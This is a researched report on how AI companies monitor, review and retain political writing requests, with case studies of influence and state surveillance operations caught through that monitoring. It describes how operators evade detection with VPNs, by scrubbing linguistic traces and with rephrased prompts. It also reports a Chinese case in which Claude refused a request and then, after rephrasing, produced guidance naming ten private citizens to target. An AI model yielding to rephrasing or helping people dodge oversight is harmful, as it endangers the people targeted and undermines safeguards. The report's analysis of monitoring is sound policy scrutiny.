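# Monitoring political writing requests to AI systems: what it costs in privacy and free expression

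## What is being monitored, and why is it disputed?

A political writing request is one in which a user asks an AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, to draft, edit, translate or plan text or images about politics, government or public affairs. Examples include a letter to a councillor, a translation of a strike leaflet, or a calmer version of a post about property tax. The companies that run these chatbots scan what users type, keep much of it for a time, and sometimes have staff read it. They do this for many reasons, including to detect fraud and child abuse. The reason at issue here is that some political requests come from people who work for a government, or for a firm it pays, and who want to sway a public debate while hiding their part in it.

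AI companies have monitored how people use their products for about as long as the products have existed. According to the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring instead. Futurism reported that in 2023 OpenAI told the news site Semafor it was working on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag political use of ChatGPT. When an automated system flags a conversation or account, it marks it for closer examination. This may include human review, in which company staff or contractors read the user's conversations.

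Politics is a small part of what people use AI systems for. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of all use of its products in 2024, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US election. Political writing is a broader category, so its share is presumably larger. Even a small share is a great deal of writing, because the total number of conversations is very large.

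A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar definitions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as deceptive efforts to change public opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes coordinated efforts that work through "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification".

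Neither company's definition requires the operator to be a foreign state or the message to be false. A domestic lobby or a public relations firm would qualify, and an operation can consist entirely of true statements and sincere-sounding opinions, provided that somebody has disguised where they come from. In June 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, likely from China, that produced comments about data centres and electricity prices, though it described the American debate they had joined as legitimate.

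### What the rules forbid and allow

Both companies revised their usage policies in the autumn of 2026. The OpenAI version effective 20 November bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". It also bars "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization here means efforts to keep people from voting. Taken literally, the ban on campaigning would prohibit a volunteer from asking ChatGPT to tidy up a candidate's speech.

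OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows campaigning to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may ask for help with speeches, talking points or slogans that a person will deliver, and with internal memos and polling summaries. It may not use the system to produce emails, posts, comments or advertisements at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. The article also prohibits "fake comments" and other astroturfing, meaning staged grassroots support. These limits apply to all users, not only those who work for a campaign.

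Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that practice is looser than the formal ban, which leaves a careful user in some doubt about what is allowed. The policy forbids campaigning and lobbying in the same line, but the help article defines only campaigning. A letter to a minister about a planning decision could be lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word.

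Anthropic started with stricter rules and has loosened them more. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (May 2024), the company clarified that nobody could use its products to advocate for a specific candidate, party, issue or position, which covers most political writing that expresses an opinion. It dropped this blanket approach in August 2025, explaining in *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found it an obstacle to "policy research, civic education, and political writing". The revision effective 12 November 2026 also removes the blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, which had hindered uses such as providing voter information in several languages, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026). Deceptive targeting remains forbidden.

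Anthropic now mainly forbids concealment. Its *Usage Policy* bars users from running fake personas or outlets that mislead people about a message's source, whether a human wrote it, or "how widely a view is held". Users also may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence the public or officials, or sell any of this as a service. The company exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule on impersonation, and its own election tests count requests for campaign content as legitimate. OpenAI's policy has no matching exemption for satire, but *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company renders some election images as cartoons to leave room for social commentary.

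Neither policy has a clause specifically about undisclosed state clients. Anthropic's sponsorship rule applies equally to a firm that writes secretly for a foreign ministry and one that writes secretly for a mining company. OpenAI can rely on its ban on deceit, and it also requires prior approval for national security and intelligence work. Both companies let governments use their services openly, sometimes on special terms. OpenAI offers no access from Russia, and Anthropic bars users in regions it does not support, so a contractor or a dissident in such a place breaks a rule by logging in, whatever they write.

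Some rules do concern content. Anthropic bars misleading information about laws, people and events, and "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a particular group or person. A user with strong but mistaken opinions could break these rules under her own name, with no operation behind her.

Still, the direction of Anthropic's changes makes violations harder to detect. A ban on advocacy is crude, but a machine can enforce it from the text alone. Banning hidden sponsorship instead leaves people much freer to write, but the text often won't show whether anyone has broken the rule.

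### Ten comments about a dam

Suppose a government plans to build a dam above a valley town. The secretary of the residents' association asks a chatbot for ten short comments opposing it, each in a different voice, such as a farmer, a retired teacher or someone who fishes the river. She plans to hand them out at the next meeting, so that members who agree can change a few words and post them under their own names. A contractor for the foreign ministry of a neighbouring country, which wants the dam stopped for its own reasons, makes the same request. He will post all ten comments from fake accounts.

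The two sets of comments may be identical, and every claim in them may be true. The wrong is in who asks for the text and what happens to it afterwards.

Under Anthropic's current rules, the contractor is in breach and the secretary is not. If she posted all ten comments herself under invented names, she would be in breach too, even though she lives in the valley and sincerely holds the views in them. OpenAI's rules also depend on other facts outside the text. If the dam went to a referendum, the comments would concern a ballot measure, and the secretary's ten might count as scaled campaign messaging. OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as scaled. Both the contractor and the secretary would have broken Anthropic's 2024 rule, because both were arguing for a position on an issue.

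A model that sees only the request about the dam must help both the secretary and the contractor or refuse both. Asking them who they are wouldn't solve this, because either could lie. Anthropic does test for something similar. In the evaluation it published in April 2026, it gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and it judged the response appropriate every time for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 99.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In longer simulated conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step, the figures were 94% and 90%. These are good scores, but Anthropic built the test cases to be either harmful or harmless, so they are little evidence of how the models would handle two requests with the same wording.

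So a company that wants to tell them apart has to look further. It can check the account's history. The contractor may have asked last month for comments about a pipeline in another country, or for a report to his client on how the dam comments performed. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write both posts and performance reviews of that work for their bosses. The company can also look for links to other accounts, such as shared payment details or the same request arriving from several users within an hour. And it can go outside its own system and search social media for the finished comments to see who posted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use several AI models at different points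 in their work, so there may be no single company that holds the whole record.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) makes a similar point about hacking tools, which also have honest uses, and says that one must look at "the full context of activity". It also describes a commercial service that ran more than a hundred social media accounts, each with its own political persona, for clients in several countries.

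Context is useful evidence but rarely proof. In the Russian case of August 2026, OpenAI's investigators had accounts whose users wrote prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic traces of their origin. An exile who writes against the Kremlin and has family in Moscow might do all of these things. The case was much stronger because investigators also had the posts themselves, the accounts that published them, and the sham research institute they promoted.

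The company examines the secretary in all these ways too, because it does not know in advance which of the two she is. It can clear her only by learning more about her than was in her request.

### The dispute

Defenders of monitoring argue that the public has an interest in knowing who is talking to it. If ten neighbours object to a dam, a planning officer learns something about local opinion. If one man in a foreign office building wrote all ten objections, the officer has been misled, even if every sentence in them is true. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI objects to operators who joined an American debate "while hiding who they were and what motivated them", and says that publishing such cases can help others resist governments that use AI for censorship and control. An AI company may also see an operation while its posts are being drafted, before a social network has anything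 to examine. Anthropic maintains that its mix of classifiers and investigators lets it act on real misuse "without hindering the millions of ordinary conversations happening every day". Some of the pressure to monitor comes from outside the industry. Mozilla Foundation researchers needed about five minutes to produce personalised campaign advertisements with an ordinary subscription, and the foundation complained that OpenAI was not enforcing its earlier political rules.

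Critics are concerned first with users who have done nothing wrong. A draft is more private than a post because it contains arguments the writer tried out and dropped, and often the reasons as well. Critics also object to false positives, which are innocent users whom the system flags or bans. The ratio of false positives to correct flags depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined users who really belong to a covert operation. Mistaken bans certainly happen. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Those totals cover bans for every reason, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for political writing.

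Other harms can occur even when monitoring makes no errors. Retention is how long a company keeps conversations, flags and account records, including after the user deletes a chat. A government can ask for anything the company has kept, and Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that official requests may include the content of conversations. Another harm is the chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them. It would affect even users whom no system ever flagged.

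Monitoring can help dissidents, but it can also flag them. They are among the main targets of state operations, and monitoring sometimes exposes the people pursuing them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose requests pointed to a large effort to suppress dissent. Yet dissidents also have good reason to hide their location and write under invented names, and Anthropic's exemption for disclosed parody and fiction does not extend to false names adopted for safety. Other people's legitimate requests can also resemble an influence operation. A journalist investigating a propaganda network may paste hundreds of its posts into a chatbot for translation, activists routinely ask for many versions of one message, and a retired man with firm views on immigration may want thirty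 comments a week and post them all himself.

Companies can lower the risk of wrongly suspending users by having a person check before they act. Anthropic wrote in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* that suspensions come with "careful human review to prevent false positives". But the review itself reduces privacy for users who had hoped nobody would read their drafts.

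## How do AI companies examine political requests, and what do they keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe parts of their monitoring in privacy policies, help pages, notices to business customers and threat reports (published case studies of users they banned for misuse). Some of the fullest descriptions concern violence or hacking, so applying them to political writing takes some inference. But together they give enough detail to work out what would probably happen to the secretary's ten comments about the dam.

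### From the request to a ban

Software examines the request first. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the ways the company prevents misuse. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes tools that include classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) and hash-matching, which compares a file with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. OpenAI checks prompts, uploads and the model's replies. Anthropic also checks both users' messages and the model's replies, and may check a reply before or after the user receives it. At this point no person has seen the text, and the user gets no notice beyond the general policy.

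The software may also look at more than one message. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is about violence, that a message can seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't entirely prevent OpenAI from looking across conversations. The company says in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* that it may still use earlier ones for "limited safety and security purposes" in rare, high-risk situations. It doesn't mention politics there. Its descriptions of monitoring also don't mention the classifier for political use that it was working on in 2023, or how high a score must be to trigger a flag.

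A flag may have consequences that the user can see. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". But a flag may also lead to a review the user doesn't know about. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" people when it takes enforcement action, and says nothing similar about flags or reviews. So if a reviewer reads the secretary's chat and decides it is innocent, she will probably never find out.

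The review is the first time a person reads the text. In April 2026, OpenAI said that when reviewing flags for violence, its reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination. For content in general, OpenAI has said only that its team "may review" what the software flags, so some flags presumably never reach a person. Contractors may also be involved, since OpenAI's privacy policy lets it give personal data to vendors of "support and safety services", though the policy doesn't specify whether they read chats. At Anthropic, only designated Trust & Safety staff may open a consumer's conversations to enforce the rules, on a need-to-know basis.

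An investigator who suspects an influence operation will want to know which other accounts belong to it. OpenAI collects plenty of information for this purpose, including names, payment details, IP addresses and device identifiers, and receives more from outside security partners. It also bans a user's other accounts and tries to stop that user from opening new ones, so it must have some way to recognise the user. It is a fairly safe inference that investigators match payment cards, devices, networks or repeated wording, but OpenAI doesn't explain its method in these documents.

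A company can link accounts across its products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used both a group of ChatGPT accounts and an API account, the kind developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. In the valley, the same sort of link would be weak evidence, because half the residents' association might have used the laptop in the village hall.

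The threat reports also show how closely investigators read. In the scam case, OpenAI published part of a status report that gave each victim's identity, the staff assigned to them and the sum the scammers hoped to extract. OpenAI redacted personal details before publication, but its investigators had presumably seen them. A political investigation could expose bystanders in the same way, for example if the secretary had pasted in her association's membership list or a journalist had uploaded notes about a source. Anthropic uses software to group and summarise large numbers of conversations during investigations, which may reduce the number that its staff open.

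Investigators then look for the finished text elsewhere. When OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, it found that batches of comments written with ChatGPT had appeared on X and Telegram, under accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world. A similar search might trace the contractor's comments about the dam to his fake accounts, and the secretary's to her neighbours, posting under their own names. This may be the step most likely to clear her, but it works only if the company still has her text. It can also fail if the members rewrote the comments or never posted them.

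If the company decides against a user after an investigation, it may ban her account and any others it attributes to her. The ban may well be the first she hears of the investigation. OpenAI says it may give her details and reasons, and she can appeal by email or through its support service. OpenAI can also share its findings with other companies or the authorities, and she may not find out.

### What gives an operation away

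OpenAI and Anthropic have described several kinds of evidence in their published cases:

- The user writes prompts in one language and wants the result in another. In a case that OpenAI classed as targeting individuals rather than as an influence operation, accounts that likely originated in China used Chinese prompts to draft English emails to American state officials and policy analysts.
- The user hides where they are. The same accounts connected through VPNs and claimed to belong to a Hong Kong consultancy, but they were mostly active during mainland office hours and used the simplified characters typical of the mainland.
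- The user orders short comments in bulk, as the Rybar accounts sometimes did.
- The user invents people. The commercial service that Anthropic banned in 2025 had Claude keep the politics of each persona consistent, and also decide whether that persona should like, share, answer or ignore a given post.
- The user brings in paperwork from the job. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations".
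- The text turns up on inauthentic accounts. Comments from the Rybar cluster appeared on accounts with no open connection to Rybar.
- The user simply admits it. Some of the Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Some of these signals are much stronger than others. The exile writing against the Kremlin might also mix languages and use a VPN, but hardly anyone outside a troll operation would have its status reports to edit. Working hours are better evidence than they may seem, because a VPN disguises where users are but not when they work. But they don't distinguish a troll from anyone else working in the same time zone.

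OpenAI and Anthropic describe this evidence after they have decided who the user was. They generally don't disclose which signal first led them to flag an account, or how many innocent accounts showed the same signal. They have an obvious reason to withhold this, since the people running these operations can read threat reports too. But without this information, readers can't tell whether a signal led investigators to an operation or was something they noticed once they were already investigating.

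### How long the companies keep it

Retention rules differ between personal accounts, business accounts and the API. The consumer periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Anthropic's main business periods come from its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The OpenAI rules in the table were current in November 2026, except the rule on banned accounts, which dates from May 2026, and the Enterprise minimum, which comes from an undated OpenAI training page. Anthropic's rules were current in June and July 2026, except those for its newest models, which were current in November 2026, and its rule on classifier results under zero-retention contracts, which is undated.

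| What the company holds | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days unless flagged (stated for business accounts) |
| Flagged chats | No fixed limit for banned content and accounts | Up to 2 years |
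| Classifier scores | Up to 30 days by default for API traffic; no separate period for consumer chats | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Business chats | In ChatGPT Enterprise, the workspace owner can set a period of 90 days or more | Saved in the product; up to 30 days after deletion |
| API traffic | Monitoring logs up to 30 days by default; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days by default; at least 30 days for the newest models |
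| Zero-retention contracts | No prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No routine storage of prompts or replies; safety classifier results kept |

For political writing, the biggest difference is how Anthropic treats flagged chats. Suppose that on 1 March 2026 the secretary asks Claude for her ten comments, then deletes the chat the next day. If nothing has flagged the chat, Anthropic should erase it by about the start of April. If a classifier has flagged it as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text until March 2028 and the classifier's scores until March 2033. Anthropic ties these longer periods to a flag by its automated systems, and doesn't say that a human must confirm the violation or that the periods end early if a reviewer clears the chat. Unless Anthropic warns her, the secretary can't tell which schedule applies.

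OpenAI sets no comparable time limit. When it bans content or an account for breaking its rules, it says it may keep the data to protect its services against further abuse. There is a reasonable argument for keeping some data, since a company that erased everything about a banned contractor would struggle to recognise him if he came back. But his payment details or a few distinctive phrases might be enough to identify him, and the rule covers the whole account.

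Companies may also keep deleted chats for other reasons. Both companies make exceptions for legal duties, such as a court order to preserve deleted chats, which OpenAI had to explain to its customers during its dispute with the *New York Times*. Anthropic also keeps chats as needed to resolve disputes or "to combat violations" of its policy, which could cover an open investigation. Companies may also have already removed the user's identity from a chat to use it in training. OpenAI exempts these copies from deletion, while Anthropic keeps de-identified training data for up to five years if the user has allowed training. A political draft may still reveal who wrote it after the name is removed if it discusses a local issue, such as a dam above one particular town.

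Companies also keep copies that users may not think of. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete a file saved separately to the user's library, so a leaflet uploaded for translation can remain after the chat is deleted. If a Claude user clicks the thumbs-down button on a reply, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

### Why businesses often get more privacy

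Under Anthropic's standard commercial terms, a business's flagged chats are subject to the same two-year and seven-year limits as a consumer's. The main advantage for businesses comes from special contracts, especially those for zero data retention, under which the AI company processes a request and then discards the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff can't review these customers' content. Individual ChatGPT users can't choose zero data retention. Their closest option is a temporary chat, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days.

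On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. It argued in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic told consumers that the change didn't affect them because it already retained their chats.

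Corporate customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that searches for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic dropped its requirement two weeks later.

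In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic presented a replacement that lets a business store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software still scans that data, but the flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. While Anthropic introduces this system, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal work. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, that option was still open in November 2026, though the company calls it temporary and still scans all traffic as it passes through.

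Money and bargaining power explain much of the difference, since a bank can take a large contract elsewhere. Regulation matters too, because many of these customers face rules about who may see legal, medical or financial information. These designs also don't transfer easily to individuals, who have no suitable person to review flags. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who looks at a flag still helps by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". A bank has compliance staff who can do this, but the secretary has nobody, and the contractor would clear all his own flags if he reviewed them.

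The same weakness could arise with a dishonest business, such as a public relations firm that secretly works for a foreign ministry. The companies guard against this partly by choosing which customers qualify for zero retention. OpenAI must approve each customer, and the customer is then responsible for making its users follow the rules. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also withdraw zero retention on particular models, and may then keep and read flagged content. It must first notify the customer in writing. It promises individuals much less notice, and they may not learn of a review even afterwards.

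Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its policy. A record that a classifier scored someone's work highly for, say, deceptive political content would reveal something about that work even without the text. This could matter to a political campaign or a human rights group.

An employer may be able to read requests even when the AI company doesn't. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access the content of members' accounts. For eligible Enterprise customers, even temporary chats remain available through a compliance tool for 30 days. An employee who wants help with a letter criticising her own industry might have more to fear from her manager than from OpenAI's investigators. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy doesn't cover people who use an app built on the API, and the app's developer may keep their writing for a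 different length of time than OpenAI does.

### What outsiders can't find out

In these policies and threat reports, neither company says how many political conversations its software flags or its staff read. Anthropic (2026) gives half-yearly totals for bans and appeals, but these leave out reviews that ended without a ban, which are the cases in which staff read innocent people's writing. Anthropic's separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, cover only certain features of Claude.ai.

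Threat reports don't show how many political conversations reviewers read, either. In its case studies, OpenAI refers to "a small set" or "a cluster" of accounts, and it has no reason to mention the accounts its investigators opened and then ruled out. The published record would look much the same whether reviewers read a few hundred political conversations a year or a few hundred thousand.

The companies might find an exact count difficult, because a system that flags spam or impersonation may not record whether the text was political, and someone would have to decide what counts as political. But Anthropic already publishes a more detailed breakdown for child safety. For the first half of 2026, it reported 12,614 cases found by matching files against known material, 2,018 found by a classifier for new material and 193 of other kinds. It could publish similar figures for influence operations,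 including how many accounts were flagged, read and cleared, without revealing which signals it looks for.

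## What has the monitoring caught, and did it matter?

The best argument for monitoring is the operations it has exposed, some of which were cruel as well as deceptive. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough detail to show what they found, often how they found it, and roughly how many people the operations reached. These cases show what monitoring can do at its best and aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it picked its most notable and novel cases.

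### Status reports from a Chinese police campaign

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. One part of the six-part plan was to use fake email accounts posing as foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians about Takaichi's stance on immigration. Other parts were to accuse her of far-right leanings and stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help.

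About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and no YouTube video using the hashtag had more than four.

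The user had other status reports edited too, and these described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One claimed that 300 operators were at work in a single province. Together they listed more than 100 tactics, including these:

- Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive.
- They provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies.
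- They posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in America, that his or her public statements had broken the law.
- They published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website.

OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, and somebody writing to his superiors has reasons to exaggerate. But several of the claims matched public evidence. Voice of America had reported the false death notices in 2023, and OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account. The user also reported an unflattering result, that fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts his unit had made on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

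This is a strong example of monitoring helping the people it is thought to endanger. Dissidents usually can't prove that a wave of abuse is organised, let alone that police officers organised it. OpenAI's account gives Hui and others some evidence to take to a social media company or a court.

This case also required very intrusive reading. OpenAI learned about the wider campaign mainly from internal documents that the user had submitted for editing. The propaganda itself did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so searching ChatGPT's replies for propaganda would have missed nearly all of it. The same kind of reading would expose a dissident group's plans, or a residents' association's minutes, if a member asked ChatGPT to edit them.

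Private documents were also important in several of Anthropic's cases. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but they named their institutions in conversation and worked on documents with official footers. An operator working for the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the intended readers. Without this material, Anthropic might still have found fake accounts but would have had more trouble identifying who was behind them.

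### Two Russian operations

OpenAI named the ChatGPT accounts it linked to the Rybar network "Fish Food." Besides writing comments for X and Telegram, the main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, such as running a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa. The user also had it edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans on the ground.

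In this case, the size of the account probably affected how far the propaganda spread much more than the text did. The user produced seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular received 57 on an account with 827. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the tweets had different wording.

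In August 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Russian-speaking users had ChatGPT write social media posts about the institute and replies to real people on Substack. OpenAI started with these posts and then examined the institute's website, which published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that investigators checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one, about migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science.

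The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The articles on the website didn't come from ChatGPT, so the promotional posts led investigators to a deception mostly built with other tools. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences. It did not claim to know how they were connected to the operators in Russia, and some of them may not have known who was behind the institute.

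### Anthropic's nine influence operations

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from governments, private firms, party supporters and an exiled opposition movement.

| Who ran it | Method and scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic, linked to a Russian state influence network | Daily material for a local radio station, presented as the work of local journalists; also staff contracts and forged government documents | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
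| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, plus more than 250 fake commenters on X | Existing investigations in the region |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | A platform for profiling Malaysian voters in all 222 constituencies and running about 1,000 fake X accounts | Internal detection |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts for outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Internal detection |
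| Staff or associates of three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts in six languages, with paid promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels | Internal investigation |
| One person in Bangladesh who favoured the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams, made with 29 Claude accounts | Internal investigation |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | An imitation of a real activist, used in live chats with his contacts; profiles of people in Iran drawn from more than 500 channels | Internal investigation |
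| One Kenyan marketer, client unknown | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister and attacking the opposition | Tip from OpenAI |
| One person working for UAE officials | About 300 fake influencers, a front charity, ghostwritten UN testimony, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament | Internal investigation |

Several of these operations were businesses. LKM's sites rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and the Kenyan marketer used the same template for a minister as for retail brands. These businesses resemble the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic banned in 2025. That service's fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. None of its posts went viral, but its operator was aiming for long-term engagement. The operator mostly promoted moderate views.

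In the MEK case, an opposition movement was endangering other opponents of the Iranian government, which complicates the idea that monitoring protects dissidents from states. The movement's operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran and sorted their targets by city, occupation, arrest history and other details. These files would put the people in them in danger if the Iranian police got hold of them. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years, so it may now hold some of the same information.

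In its list of general trends, Anthropic refers to ghostwritten testimony in the UAE case as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in its account of the case, Anthropic says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If the testimony didn't, the operation was much less successful than the list suggests.

### States watching their critics

Anthropic also described surveillance operations, many of which targeted people like those targeted in OpenAI's Chinese case. A cluster of accounts linked to Chinese police and state security monitored "Teacher Li", a dissident who shares protest footage. The user in OpenAI's case had also described harassing him. One security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

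Another user, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user looked for people who had money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could pressure them. Two other Chinese operations produced files on religious leaders, including Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhists, and briefings that rated foreign news by political sensitivity.

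In Iran, two units linked to the security services used 16 Claude accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and had Claude help analyse 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks. Other Iranian users profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, designed mass surveillance software, and built phishing pages themed around tools for evading censorship.

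Anthropic caught one commercial system before anyone had used it on real targets, as far as it could tell. The system sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, and its builders had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. But in Mali, Anthropic banned a consultant only after he had used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. He had the warrant requirement removed from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could cut off Claude's engineering help but couldn't shut the platform down.

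These alarming cases don't all support monitoring political writing. The Malian consultant was writing software, and a company could look for surveillance tools without examining anyone's letters to a minister. The Chinese briefings are harder to distinguish from legitimate requests, because a human rights researcher might also ask Claude to collect and summarise critical news about China. Anthropic says little about how it first noticed any of the surveillance cases, so it is hard to know which kind of monitoring caught them.

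The models' own refusals also blocked some of the misuse. In the Central African case, the user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would go after them, and Claude refused. Refusals don't require staff to read anything, but users can sometimes get around them. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude first refused to prepare a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target.

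### How far did the operations spread?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) devised in *The Breakout Scale* to compare operations while they are still running. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up them as its message spreads from where the operators planted it to new communities, platforms and media. The table shows OpenAI's ratings from February and August and Anthropic's from September.

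| Category | What it requires | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | LKM's fake news sites; the Malaysian platform; the MEK-linked network |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food (top end); International Burke Institute (low end); the Iranian institutions; Bangladeshi fake news; the UAE operation |
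| 4 | Pickup by mainstream media | Central African radio; "Trolling Stone" (low end); "No Bell" (low end) |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or politicians | None |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |
| Not rated | | China's "cyber special operations"; the Russian state-media accounts |

OpenAI's February report describes the other two operations. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina, and regional news sites there published some of its articles. "No Bell", which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta, placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, many under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. Neither had much success on social media. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions or comments.

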